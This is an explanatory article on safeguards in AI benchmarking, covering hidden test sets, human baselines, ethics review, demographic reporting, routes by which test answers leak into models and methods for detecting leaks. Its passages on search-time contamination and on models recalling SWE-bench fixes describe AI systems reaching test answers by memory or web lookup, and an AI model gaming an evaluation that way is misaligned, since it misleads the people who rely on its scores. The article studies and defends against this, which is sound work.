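# Safeguards in AI evaluation: hidden test sets, human baselines, ethics review and demographic reporting, and why they are often missing

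## What is a benchmark score meant to show, and which four safeguards protect it?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. As in a school exam, every system gets the same questions and is marked by the same rule, and the result is usually a single number. Many benchmarks now test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from enormous amounts of text and answer in text.

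People use benchmark scores for more than ranking models. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 110 studies of benchmarks' weaknesses. They say scores shape the direction of AI development and play a growing part in regulation, and they think people trust scores too much. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) point out in *Benchmark Contamination* that performance claims already inform decisions about patients, defendants and job applicants.

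Suppose a research group writes a medical benchmark of 500 multiple-choice questions, gives it to a new language model and reports a score of 83%, meaning that the model got 415 questions right. A hospital manager who reads the paper, however, wants to know whether the model knows enough medicine to help the hospital's doctors. To conclude from the score that it does, the manager has to make several assumptions, and can check very few of them from the score alone.

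### Building a benchmark

The group starts by collecting items, each a question or task with a reference answer. Items can come from licensing exams, textbooks, hospital records or patients' messages. Raters, also called annotators, then write or check these answers, and sometimes grade the systems' replies. The items used to score a system make up the test set, as distinct from the material used to train it. Finally the group runs the systems, applies the scoring rule and publishes a paper.

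A single benchmark score can take a lot of work to produce. To build *LiveClin*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) sampled 2,150 case reports from the first half of 2025, across 72 groups of diseases. Case reports are papers in which doctors describe individual patients. One AI agent turned each report into three to six linked questions, each with ten options, that follow the patient from arrival to long-term care. A second agent criticised the drafts until they met a set standard, and a third screened out question sets that looked flawed. Then 239 licensed physicians checked the remaining sets, with senior doctors inspecting the first reviewers' work. This review took nearly 1,800 paid hours. The finished benchmark has 1,407 cases and 6,605 questions, and the group tested 26 models on it.

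Free-text answers need a different kind of marking. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses discussions from online medical communities in which a verified physician replied. A language model breaks each physician's advice into criteria that a grader marks as met or not, such as whether the answer identified norovirus as the likely cause or wrongly suggested antibiotics. Each criterion has a weight between −10 and 10. The score for a case is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights, with a minimum of zero. For example, if a case has criteria worth 10, 6, 4 and −8, an answer that meets the first two but also makes the error worth −8 scores 8 out of 20, or 40%.

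The scoring rule can greatly change the reported score, even when the model's answers stay the same. Wang and colleagues count a case as correct only if the model answers every question about that patient correctly. Suppose the invented benchmark had 100 patients with five questions each, and the group adopted this rule. If the model's mistakes were independent of one another, its score would fall from 83% to about 39%, since 0.83 to the fifth power is roughly 0.39.

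*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides the life of a medical benchmark into five phases: design, dataset construction, technical implementation, validity checks, and documentation and governance. The order matters for safeguards because a group has to settle most of them early. It cannot make answers secret again after posting them online, and an ethics committee cannot give advance approval to a finished study.

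### What the 83% is supposed to stand for

The manager cares about those 500 questions only as a sign of medical skill. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who were writing about traits that, unlike temperature, no instrument can measure directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) lays out the steps: a phenomenon of interest, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim based on the result. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.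 Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid for grade-school mathematics but see a problem when people use it to make claims about logical reasoning in general. Decades of observing human candidates support the use of medical licensing exams as a proxy for readiness to practise, but Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that the proxy holds for a language model. A benchmark may sometimes track a different ability from the one intended. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that BBQ-accuracy, a score meant to measure social bias, ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks did than like other bias benchmarks did.

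No safeguard can establish construct validity by itself. A benchmark could have all four safeguards below and still test little beyond exam technique. They can, however, address particular ways a reader may misinterpret a score or a research group may wrong the people it depends on.

### Four questions for a careful reader

Some of the doubt about the 83% comes from chance. With 500 questions, the usual statistical margin runs from about 80% to 86%. A longer test would narrow that range, but it would not remove four other doubts, which the range does not account for.

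**Had the model seen the answers?** Angulo and colleagues imagine two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by using the answer key. With AI systems, it is harder to tell how a score was earned because outsiders usually cannot inspect what a model saw in training. Researchers use "leakage" to mean any route by which information about the answers reaches the system, and they call a score "contaminated" if leakage may have raised it. Suppose that 200 of the 500 questions had been on a public website and the model had memorised their answers. It then got 215 of the other 300 right, which is 72%. If the two groups of questions were equally hard, 72% is a better guide to how the model would do on new questions than the overall 83%, and a manager who relied on the 83% would expect too much. The safeguard is a hidden test set, whose questions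 and answers the group keeps from the public and from model developers. This protection is partial because secrecy does not close every route for leakage.

A **human baseline** is the score people get on the same questions as the model. It is a clinician baseline if those people are health professionals and a lay baseline if they have no relevant training. Suppose a model scores 83% on a medical test. If practising doctors average 95%, the model falls well short of them, but if they average 70%, it beats them on this test. If people who never studied medicine score 78%, the questions can probably be answered from their wording or common sense, and the model's 83% would be weak evidence of medical knowledge.

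LiveClin shows how misleading a percentage can be without a human baseline. The best of the 26 models got only 35.7% of cases right, largely because the test and its scoring rule were hard. When Wang and colleagues tested physicians on 100 of the cases, two OpenAI models from 2025, o3 and GPT-5, scored slightly higher than the attending physicians but lower than the more senior chief physicians. Human baselines can mislead too, because people's scores depend on how they are tested. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people questions about pictures and found that accuracy on a single benchmark could shift by as much as 24 percentage points depending on how long they saw the picture and whether they read the question first.

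**Did the group treat the people and records properly?** A medical benchmark can depend on raters who label items, volunteers who sit the test for the baseline, and patients whose illnesses supply the questions. The patients may not know they are involved. LiveMedBench, for example, turns descriptions of people's symptoms in online discussions into test items. The risks to these people include exposure of private information and, in some studies, harm from the task itself. Ethics review guards against these risks by having an independent committee examine a study before the researchers use people or their data. In the United States, this committee is called an institutional review board, or IRB. The FDA, the US drug regulator, states in *Institutional Review Boards (IRBs) and Protection of Human Subjects in Clinical Trials* that IRB review of the biomedical research it regulates is meant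 to protect participants' rights and welfare, both in advance and through periodic review.

Ethics review differs from the other three safeguards, which all affect what the score means. It mainly protects people and does not make a score more accurate. If the invented group had copied 500 patient records without permission, the model would still have scored 83%. That score might even have been more useful to the manager than one from exam questions, because real records are closer to hospital work. A committee may ask for changes that also improve a study, but that is a by-product. Ethics approval is therefore not a sign of good measurement, and researchers still need it when their measurement is sound.

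Demographic reporting means stating the relevant characteristics of the patients, the raters and the baseline participants. It guards against applying a score to people whom the evidence does not cover. Wang and colleagues, for instance, acknowledge that their source of case reports underrepresents low-resource regions. An overall score can also hide gaps between groups. Suppose 400 of the 500 questions concern patients under 65 and 100 concern older patients, and the model gets 348 of the first group right and 67 of the second. The total is still 415, but the model scores 87% for younger patients and 67% for older ones, which the manager of a geriatric ward would need to know. For this reason, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, advise evaluators to plan separate analyses by age group, sex, race and ethnicity.

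Raters matter because their judgements can become the answer key. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites considerable research in which labels depend on the raters as well as the items. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, adds that on some subjective tasks disagreement often reflects social perspective rather than noise. How much this matters depends on the question. Competent raters from anywhere should agree on the arithmetic of a drug dose, but they may well differ on whether a reply to a frightened patient was too blunt. On questions like the second, the 83% partly measures agreement with whichever raters the group hired.

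### When the paper is silent

Suppose the paper on the 500-question benchmark contains nothing about one of these safeguards. The group may not have used it, may have used it and left it out of the paper, or may have had no occasion for it. The possibilities look like this:

| Safeguard | Not used | Used but not reported | Did not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden test set | The group posted all 500 questions and answers online | The group held back 200 questions and left this out of the paper | A program writes new questions for every run, so there is no fixed answer key to hide |
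| Human baseline | Nobody sat the test | Ten doctors sat the test, but the group left out their scores | The task is one that no person could attempt, such as searching a million records in a minute |
| Ethics review | The group used identifiable patient records without going to a committee | A committee approved the study, but the paper omits the approval | The authors wrote and checked every item from textbooks, with no outside participants or patient data |
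| Demographic reporting | The group never recorded who its raters were | The group recorded its raters' ages and specialties but did not publish them | A formula produces every answer, and no rater, patient or baseline participant is involved |

The last row fits awkwardly because demographic reporting means giving readers the demographic details. A group that collects them but keeps them private has done only part of the work.

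Kang and colleagues found that benchmark papers left out how human participants had viewed the test images. They called this a gap in documentation and did not infer that the original studies were careless. The same caution applies to any audit, meaning here a study that counts how many papers or reports state that a safeguard was used, because that count may differ from how often the safeguard was actually used.

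It can be hard to decide whether a safeguard applies. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022) explains that under US rules, a study with no human subjects needs no ethics review. A study with human subjects may qualify as exempt, but an IRB has to certify the exemption, so "exempt" does not mean the same as "not applicable". When Angulo and colleagues had two trained outside coders examine documents about AI evaluations, the coders disagreed mostly about when an item applied, and less about what a document contained.

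Authors can explain why a safeguard is missing so that readers don't have to guess. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, calls on developers who give no human baseline to explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible. Angulo and colleagues accept "unknown" as an entry in their disclosure form, which suits cases where a benchmark's makers cannot find out what a company trained its model on.

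The harm from not reporting a safeguard also depends on the safeguard. If a committee reviewed the study, the patients were still protected even if the paper doesn't mention the review. An unreported hidden test set may likewise have prevented an inflated score, although readers have no reason to assume one was used. But an unreported human baseline is of no use to the hospital manager, who still has nothing to compare the 83% with.

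## How do test answers reach a model, and can this be detected?

Most people think of leaks like the invented benchmark's 200 questions on a public website, but Angulo and colleagues distinguish four other kinds. Their August 2026 taxonomy sorts leaks by when the information arrived, in training or during the test, and by what it was about. They count information as a leak only if it lets a system reach the answer without relying on the ability the score is meant to measure. Learning pharmacology from textbooks therefore gives a model no unfair advantage on a pharmacology test, unlike learning the answer key.

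### Five routes

Test answers reach a model most directly when the test items themselves appear in its training data, whether word for word, translated, reformatted or partly paraphrased. Developers collect much of that data automatically from the web, so they can unintentionally include a benchmark that was posted online. Outsiders can check for this in Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish its training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in one of the Olmo training datasets. The Olmo team reported ZebraLogic scores and had run standard filters to remove test items. It has since fixed the error.

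A benchmark can also stay secret while its source documents are public. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private clinical-genomics benchmark whose questions come from published case reports. Even if the questions never leak, a model trained on those reports can recall which gene each one named instead of working it out. Expert fields are prone to this because their questions need accepted answers, which tend to come from publications. LiveClin, the benchmark built from case reports of early 2025, could have the same problem with any model trained on those reports.

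Sometimes the answer to a test question becomes public after the date the question assumes. Suppose a test presents the evidence available in 2020 and asks which gene causes a disease, and researchers identify the gene in 2023. A model trained on text up to 2022 has to reason from the evidence, while one trained on text up to 2024 may remember the discovery. If the question is new and nothing in the training data resembles it, a search for copied text would find nothing.

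Familiar patterns are harder to recognise as a leak. The test items are new, but the training data contain so many of the same type that the model can answer without the intended reasoning. Angulo and colleagues point to models that do well on newly written word problems but fail when someone changes the names and numbers or adds an irrelevant clause.

Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, using either exact copies of 125 questions or reworded versions with the same logic. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on those questions, and by about as much on the other half, which the model had not trained on. Accuracy did not change on a related benchmark, but the comparison is weak because Olmo 3 scored near chance there. The model seems to have improved at MuSR questions more than at reasoning. The researchers also estimated that such reworded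 questions occur naturally in training data at a rate of about 4 in 10,000. Training at that rate still raised scores on unseen MuSR questions by 10 to 11 points.

Finally, a system can find the answers during the test, either on the web or in files it can access. Angulo and colleagues call this acquired contamination. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that answers to nearly a quarter of the questions they used from MedMCQA, a medical exam benchmark, could be found online, and that finding answers this way inflated scores by up to 4% on the benchmarks they studied. The effect can be much smaller. Anthropic lowered its model Claude Opus 4.6's score on one web-browsing test from 86.81% to 86.57% after finding 11 affected answers.

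Acquired contamination happens during a particular run of the test. A benchmark's makers can't rule it out in advance because they don't control what a later evaluator lets the system access. The other routes also have different remedies, and keeping the test set hidden blocks only the direct route.

### How much a leak adds to the score

If a model's accuracy is *a* on items that did not leak and *b* on items that did, and a fraction *f* of the items leaked, its reported score is (1 − *f*)*a* + *fb*. For example, if the model's true accuracy is 60%, a fifth of the items leaked, and it gets 95% of those right, the reported score is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 95 = 48 + 19 = 67%. The leak inflates the score by *f*(*b* − *a*), or 0.2 × 35 = 7 points.

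The same leak raises a strong model's score less than a weak model's. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would score 91%, while one with a true accuracy of 60% would score 67%, so the gap between them would shrink from 30 points to 24. A leak can also reverse a ranking. A clean model that scores 65% would rank below the contaminated model at 67%, even though its true accuracy is five points higher.

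In practice *b* varies a great deal, because a model that has seen an item can't always use it. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the contaminated share of the test set ranged from 1% to 47% across six multiple-choice benchmarks. Models generally did significantly better on contaminated items in two of them, ARC and HellaSwag, but contamination made little difference in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. For tasks that require a written solution, *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that memorisation depended on the length of the solution and on how much randomness the model used in generating text.

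The formula also assumes that the leak does not change *a*. This assumption failed in the MuSR experiment, where accuracy rose on both halves of the benchmark. An auditor who compared the two halves would have found almost no gap and might have declared the score clean, even though the overall score was about 20 points higher than before the leak.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model receives a real bug report and the code as it stood before the repair, and it passes if its changes satisfy automatic tests that it can't see. The original human repair is public, and so is much of the discussion around it. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 as a checked version of an earlier one, and developers began routinely reporting scores on it.

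In February 2026 the company stopped doing so. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination and faulty marking as the two reasons. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4%, about 82 tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required specific implementation details, such as a function name that wasn't in the bug report, and so rejected fixes that worked. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the task description. The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because the review covered only tasks that a strong model had struggled with.

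OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 received each task's description, tests and original fix, and had 15 turns to draw out what the other models could recall. Another model graded how much task-specific detail they reproduced. Where the evidence looked strong, a further check tested whether GPT-5's questions had given too much away, and staff reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task text. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the task's identification number.

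The two faults make each other worse. If a test demands a name that the task description leaves out, a model that remembers the original repair has an advantage over one that relies on programming skill alone. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software version in which that parameter had probably first appeared. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, and some of that gain may have come from models remembering the original repairs.

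How much is unclear, because the published examples show that each model had seen some of the tasks but don't give the leaked fraction or the accuracy on leaked items, which the formula above requires. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same procedure found fewer and milder cases. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which describes the older benchmark and Epoch AI's own runs of it, is now labelled "Flawed".

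### Three problems in one set of brain scans

Similar problems occur in medical imaging. Many papers report accuracy above 98% for programs trained to recognise brain tumours on MRI scans, mostly on a few public collections. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) audits the three most widely used collections. The main one has 5,600 training images and 1,600 test images, each labelled as one of three tumour types or as having no tumour.

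They first looked for duplicates by shrinking every scan to a small greyscale grid and measuring how closely each test image correlated with each training image. Of the 1,600 test images, 460 (28.8%) had a near-duplicate in the training set. In a second collection, 22.3% of test images matched a training image byte for byte. The first collection had been built partly from the second and contained 82.9% of it. A researcher who trained on one and used the other as an external test would therefore mostly be testing on training images.

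The training and test sets also shared patients. An MRI study produces many slices of the same head. Two slices of one tumour show nearly the same thing, but they are different files, so a search for duplicates would not flag them. The original release behind part of the main collection has 3,064 slices from 233 patients, about 13 each. Vangala and colleagues traced 201 test images back to that release, and 192 of them (95.5%) came from patients who were also in the training set. They could not trace the remaining test images, so the overlap among those is unknown.

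The no-tumour images also came from one source and the tumour images from others, so anything that reveals a file's origin also hints at the diagnosis. To measure how strong this hint was, the group trained a simple classifier only on file properties such as dimensions, file size and compression settings. It told tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 0.959, where guessing gives 0.5. ResNet-50, an image-recognition network common in this literature, reached 0.967, and the best network 0.989. On a control set of chest X-rays, classifying by file properties did no better than guessing on the official test images. The networks were not given the file properties, but they could pick up related traces in the pixels, such as differences in framing or brightness.

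Vangala and colleagues then removed the 460 duplicated test images and scored nine types of network again. Balanced accuracy barely changed, rising by 0.009 on average, and the best network stayed at 0.950 on the four-class task. In the formula, *f* was large but *b* was about the same as *a*, so the inflation was roughly zero. The networks may not have memorised individual scans, since training was short and varied the images slightly on each pass. The duplicates may also have been no easier than the other test images, or the task may have been so easy without memorisation that memorisation added nothing.

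Removing duplicates can't show that the benchmark is sound, because it can only reveal an advantage that duplicates have over the other images. The other 1,140 test images still come from the same mixture of sources, often probably from the same patients. Maps of which pixels influenced the predictions put almost 30% of the weight outside the brain, for both duplicated and other images. A network could score in the high nineties here by recognising either tumours or where the files came from. Vangala and colleagues conclude that these scores can't show whether published tumour classifiers work, though they do not say that the classifiers fail. They add that the file-properties check, which takes minutes, would have exposed the problem.

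### Looking for a leak

The brain-scan audit was possible because anyone can download both the training data and the test data. A commercial language model's training data is usually secret, so the choice of detection method depends largely on what the investigator can access.

| Method | What the investigator looks for | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | Passages that the test and the training data share | The training data |
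| Canary string | A unique marker that the model can reproduce | The model's answers, and a marker placed before release |
| Likelihood-based test | Test text that the model finds unusually predictable | The probability the model gives each word, and usually comparable text it has not seen |
| Order-permutation test | A preference for the published order of the items | The probabilities the model gives to long passages |
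| Activation probe | Internal activity that differs between test items and unseen ones | The model's internal values, and comparable unseen text |
| Matched new items | A lower score on fresh questions of the same kind | The model's answers, and the means to write or find the questions |

The usual way to detect test items in training data is to cut each item into short runs of text and search the data for each run. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3, so a 40-word question yielded 28 runs. This method can miss paraphrases, because changing one word in every twelve leaves no 13-word run intact. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several developers' published filters to pairs of training and test items that had the same content in different words, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. Their own search compared meanings, with a language model judging the closest matches.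 It found at least one equivalent training item for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks, and for about 76% of problems in CodeForces, a set of harder competition problems.

Looser matching can flag images that aren't duplicates. When Vangala and colleagues tried a common technique for finding near-identical pictures, it flagged 93% of the test images in the chest X-ray set, which had no duplicates, because scans of the same body part look alike. An investigator without the training data can search the public web instead, as the 2023 contamination report did, but that leaves out anything a developer bought or collected privately.

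A **canary string** is a unique run of characters that a benchmark's makers put in its files. *Reasons to care about canary strings* traces the practice to BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks from 2022. Developers can search their training data for the string and drop any file that contains it, and outsiders can prompt a finished model to produce it. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for discrimination by AI agents, checks for an exact match, then for near matches, in case a model has memorised the string with a character wrong.

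The filter works only if developers cooperate. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that it can't stop a developer who wants to train on the test data. Copies of the questions may also circulate without the string. Conversely, a model can learn the string from a web page that discusses it but contains no test questions. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) describes a watermark that is harder to remove than a canary string. The benchmark's makers reword the questions to embed a faint statistical pattern, and later test whether a model has learned it. Like the canary string, the watermark must be added before release, so it can't help with benchmarks already in use.

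**Likelihood-based tests.** A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, and text from its training data tends to get higher probabilities. The difference is tiny for a single item, and some sentences are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen them. Better methods therefore pool many items, computing several probability-based measures for the suspect benchmark and for a similar set that the model has certainly not seen, then testing whether the two differ by more than chance. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant called CoDeC, which puts another example from the same dataset in front of each item. This usually raises the probabilities a model gives to unfamiliar data, but may lower them for data it trained on.

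*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tried three of these methods on 25 models, some of them medical, mostly in cases where the right answer was known. The methods were right in 201 of 335 tests, or 60%. One set of 32 tests used samples about the size of a benchmark, half of them from the models' training data. The method that compared samples with real unseen text got 28 right, while a version that generated artificial comparison text got 12. CoDeC got 16 because it flagged every sample as training data.

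**Order-permutation tests.** The order of questions in a benchmark file is often arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should not systematically favor that order. The investigator measures the probability the model assigns to the questions in their published order, then shuffles them many times and measures again. If the model has not seen the file, the published order has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring higher than all of 999 random shuffles. This holds only if the order really was arbitrary, because any model might assign a higher probability to a file sorted by topic than to a shuffled one. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, notes that the test misses questions that reached the model one at a time, in paraphrase or in a file with a different layout.

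**Activation probes.** While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier meant to distinguish possibly leaked test items from unseen ones using these activations alone. It may detect memorization that doesn't show in the model's output. Braun restricts the probe to activations computed before the model reaches the answer. Otherwise the probe might detect how well the model can answer the question, in which case it couldn't show whether contamination explains a high score.

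**Matched new items.** The last method is to write new questions as similar as possible to the old ones, without examining the model's internals. For GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, researchers commissioned GSM1k, which matches the original on the share of people who solve each problem, the number of steps and the size of the answers. A model that does much worse on the new set may have been relying on memory, or the new questions may just be harder. If a model has absorbed the pattern of the benchmark, as in the MuSR experiment, it will do well on both sets and the comparison won't reveal the problem.

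*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to SWE-bench Verified. It paired the benchmark's tasks with other bug repairs from the same projects, of similar date and size, and tested whether models could guess which files each repair had changed. Dropping every pair in which either bug report revealed the file left 100 pairs. GPT-4.1 had the right file among its top three guesses for 71% of benchmark tasks and 61% of the others. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 64% and 57%. Both gaps point towards contamination, but their uncertainty ranges include zero, running from −3 to +23 points for GPT-4.1 and from −7 to +21 for DeepSeek. A real inflation of seven points could easily go undetected in a sample of that size. The comparison repairs were also public, so the models might have seen both kinds.

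They also tried to score how much of each original repair the models could reproduce, and checked the automatic scorer against human judgement. The scorer failed the check because both matches it reported for DeepSeek were false alarms. These results don't contradict OpenAI's, which came from different models and showed recall of particular tasks, not an average effect.

### Telling old text from new

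Likelihood-based tests and activation probes can both pick up differences in vocabulary rather than a model's memory of the questions, which made some of them look much better than they are. Suppose an investigator compares medical questions from 2021, which may have been in a model's training data, with questions written in 2026, which can't have been. The newer questions mention newer drugs and guidelines, so a detector can separate the two sets by vocabulary alone and appear to work, even if the model has memorized none of the questions.

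Braun describes how this happened with WikiMIA, a popular test for detectors that uses older Wikipedia text as the seen examples and newer text as the unseen ones. Researchers found that a classifier could do well on it without using the language model. An earlier activation probe scored 69.8 on WikiMIA, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. It scored lower on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated, where the seen and unseen items came from the same dataset: 54.0 for items that appeared once in training and 51.9 for items that appeared twice.

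Braun built a stricter probe that subtracts the part of the difference due to the text itself. But the amount subtracted varied more from one random split of the data to the next than the result it was meant to correct. One finding looked strong at first, with a probability of 0.0075 of arising by chance, but that rose to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for this variation. The probe also found nothing in the deliberately contaminated models, the one setting with a known leak.

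Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, propose that before trusting a detector, researchers train a classifier on the text alone to see whether it can tell the suspect set from the comparison set. If it can, the two sets differ in ways unrelated to memorization. In six of their own comparisons, where the two sets came from different collections, the text-only classifier scored 95 out of 100, and they treated those results as confounded. When they split a single collection at random, the score fell to between 48 and 54. Few benchmarks have a comparison set that well matched, because someone would have had to hold back part of the original or write a close equivalent.

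### What a negative result is worth

A detector that finds no contamination may have had little chance of finding any. Shihab and colleagues calculate how large a leak must be for a given detector to find it reliably. They measure a detector's strength as *e*, the gap between its average readings on seen and unseen items, divided by the normal spread of its readings on unseen ones. For a detector that raises false alarms 5% of the time and should catch a leak 80% of the time, the smallest fraction of leaked items it can detect is roughly 2.486 / (*e*√*m*), where *m* is the number of items tested.

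In the 500-question benchmark, a leak would have to cover about 22% of the questions (111) to be reliably detected if *e* is 0.5, and 56% (278) if *e* is 0.2. In the second case, a leak of the 200 questions on the public website would probably go unnoticed. Because *m* is under a square root, a detector half as strong needs four times as many items to find the same leak, and a benchmark has a limited number. Detectors may do worse than these figures suggest. When Shihab and colleagues used this kind of formula to choose sample sizes, the detectors fell short of the intended 80% detection rate in all nine comparisons that passed their checks, catching the leak between 1% and 74% of the time.

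The strength of the signal also depends on the form of the leak. In another experiment they trained a small model on four copies each of 200 items from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Averaged over five runs, the signal was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for copies with the words shuffled. When the training data contained only the answers or explanations, the signal was −0.01, no different from that of a model that had seen none of it. Later training can also hide a leak. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that ten detectors became less accurate after further training, while the inflated scores persisted.

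Most of these difficulties apply at once to a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights and training data private. An outsider can't search the training data or read the activations, and may not get word probabilities. Even with probabilities, the outsider rarely has items known to be in the training data or comparable items known to be absent, and measuring *e* requires both. If a detector caught 30% of leaks and raised false alarms 5% of the time, which is a generous assumption, a positive result would raise an investigator's estimate of the chance of a leak from 50% to about 86%, while a negative result would lower it only to about 42%.

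Angulo and colleagues ask evaluators who enter "unknown" on the disclosure form to specify whether nobody outside could check, somebody could have checked but didn't, or the evaluator knows and is keeping it confidential. For training data, the first answer is often true. It is hard to justify for the other two routes by which answers reach a model, since any evaluator can change the names and numbers in a question and score it again, or read the record of what a system did during the test.

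## What does a hidden test set protect against, and what does it leave open?

Because a leak is hard to detect afterwards, many benchmark makers try to prevent one by keeping the questions and answers secret. Secrecy blocks only the most direct of the five routes, and readers have to trust whoever holds the questions. The common designs differ mainly in who holds them.

### Five ways to hide a test

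The simplest design is a fully private test set. Its makers publish scores and a description, but nobody outside their group sees the questions, so readers can't tell whether the questions are any good. If a model's weights are public, the makers can download the model and test it on their own computers without sharing the questions. A closed model is harder to test this way, because the makers normally have to send the questions to the company that runs it.

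Publishing a sample of a hidden test set lets outsiders judge whether the questions are fair. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) released about 20% of its 544 prompts, drawn from across the benchmark's categories, and held back the rest. The tasks should be easy for people. One public task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. But developers can also train on the sample. The MuSR experiment showed that such training can raise scores on questions the model never saw, so the private questions aren't safe if they closely resemble the public ones.

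Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, had probably sent some of the private prompts outside the company before the release. They wrote new questions and kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. One of the five was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so testing the questions presumably meant sending them to a competitor.

With a scoring server, developers submit their answers or their whole system, and the server returns a score. If they submit only answers, they must see the questions, so only the answer key stays secret. Everyone has to trust the operator to mark all submissions alike and not to change the test. *AgentFairBench* partly addresses this with a published commitment that lets a third party audit its held-out questions without seeing them. Such a commitment is typically a short code computed from the files. If the operator later swapped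 a question, the code would no longer match, but a match wouldn't mean the questions were good.

Other benchmark makers keep replacing the questions. LiveClin and LiveMedBench, the medical benchmarks described earlier, draw on recent cases so that models are less likely to have trained on them. A new question is safe only until a later model trains on it. Replacing questions also makes scores from March and September hard to compare if the September questions were harder.

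| Design | Who can see the questions | What readers take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fully private set | The makers, and usually any company whose closed model they test | The questions are sound and nobody has passed them on |
| Public sample, private remainder | Everyone sees the sample | The sample represents the rest but doesn't teach models to answer it |
| Scoring server | The operator, and sometimes the developers | The operator marks fairly and limits attempts |
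| Rotating or new items | Often everyone, after a while | New items are as hard as old ones and really are new |
| Secure environment | The evaluator | The hardware, the cloud company and the software |

### Testing a model that nobody hands over

Until recently, outside evaluators of a closed model had to send their questions to the company or persuade it to hand over the weights. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights just to protect a benchmark. Evaluators have mostly relied on contracts and companies' promises not to log their questions.

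*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced an alternative in which Google DeepMind let outsiders test one of its Gemini models without either side seeing the other's material. The method uses a secure enclave, a chip that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip uses a secret key installed at the factory to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed to before sending anything.

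The company then uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its questions, both encrypted. Each side reviews the other's code, though either may black out trade secrets. The blacked-out parts can call only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever side they agreed on.

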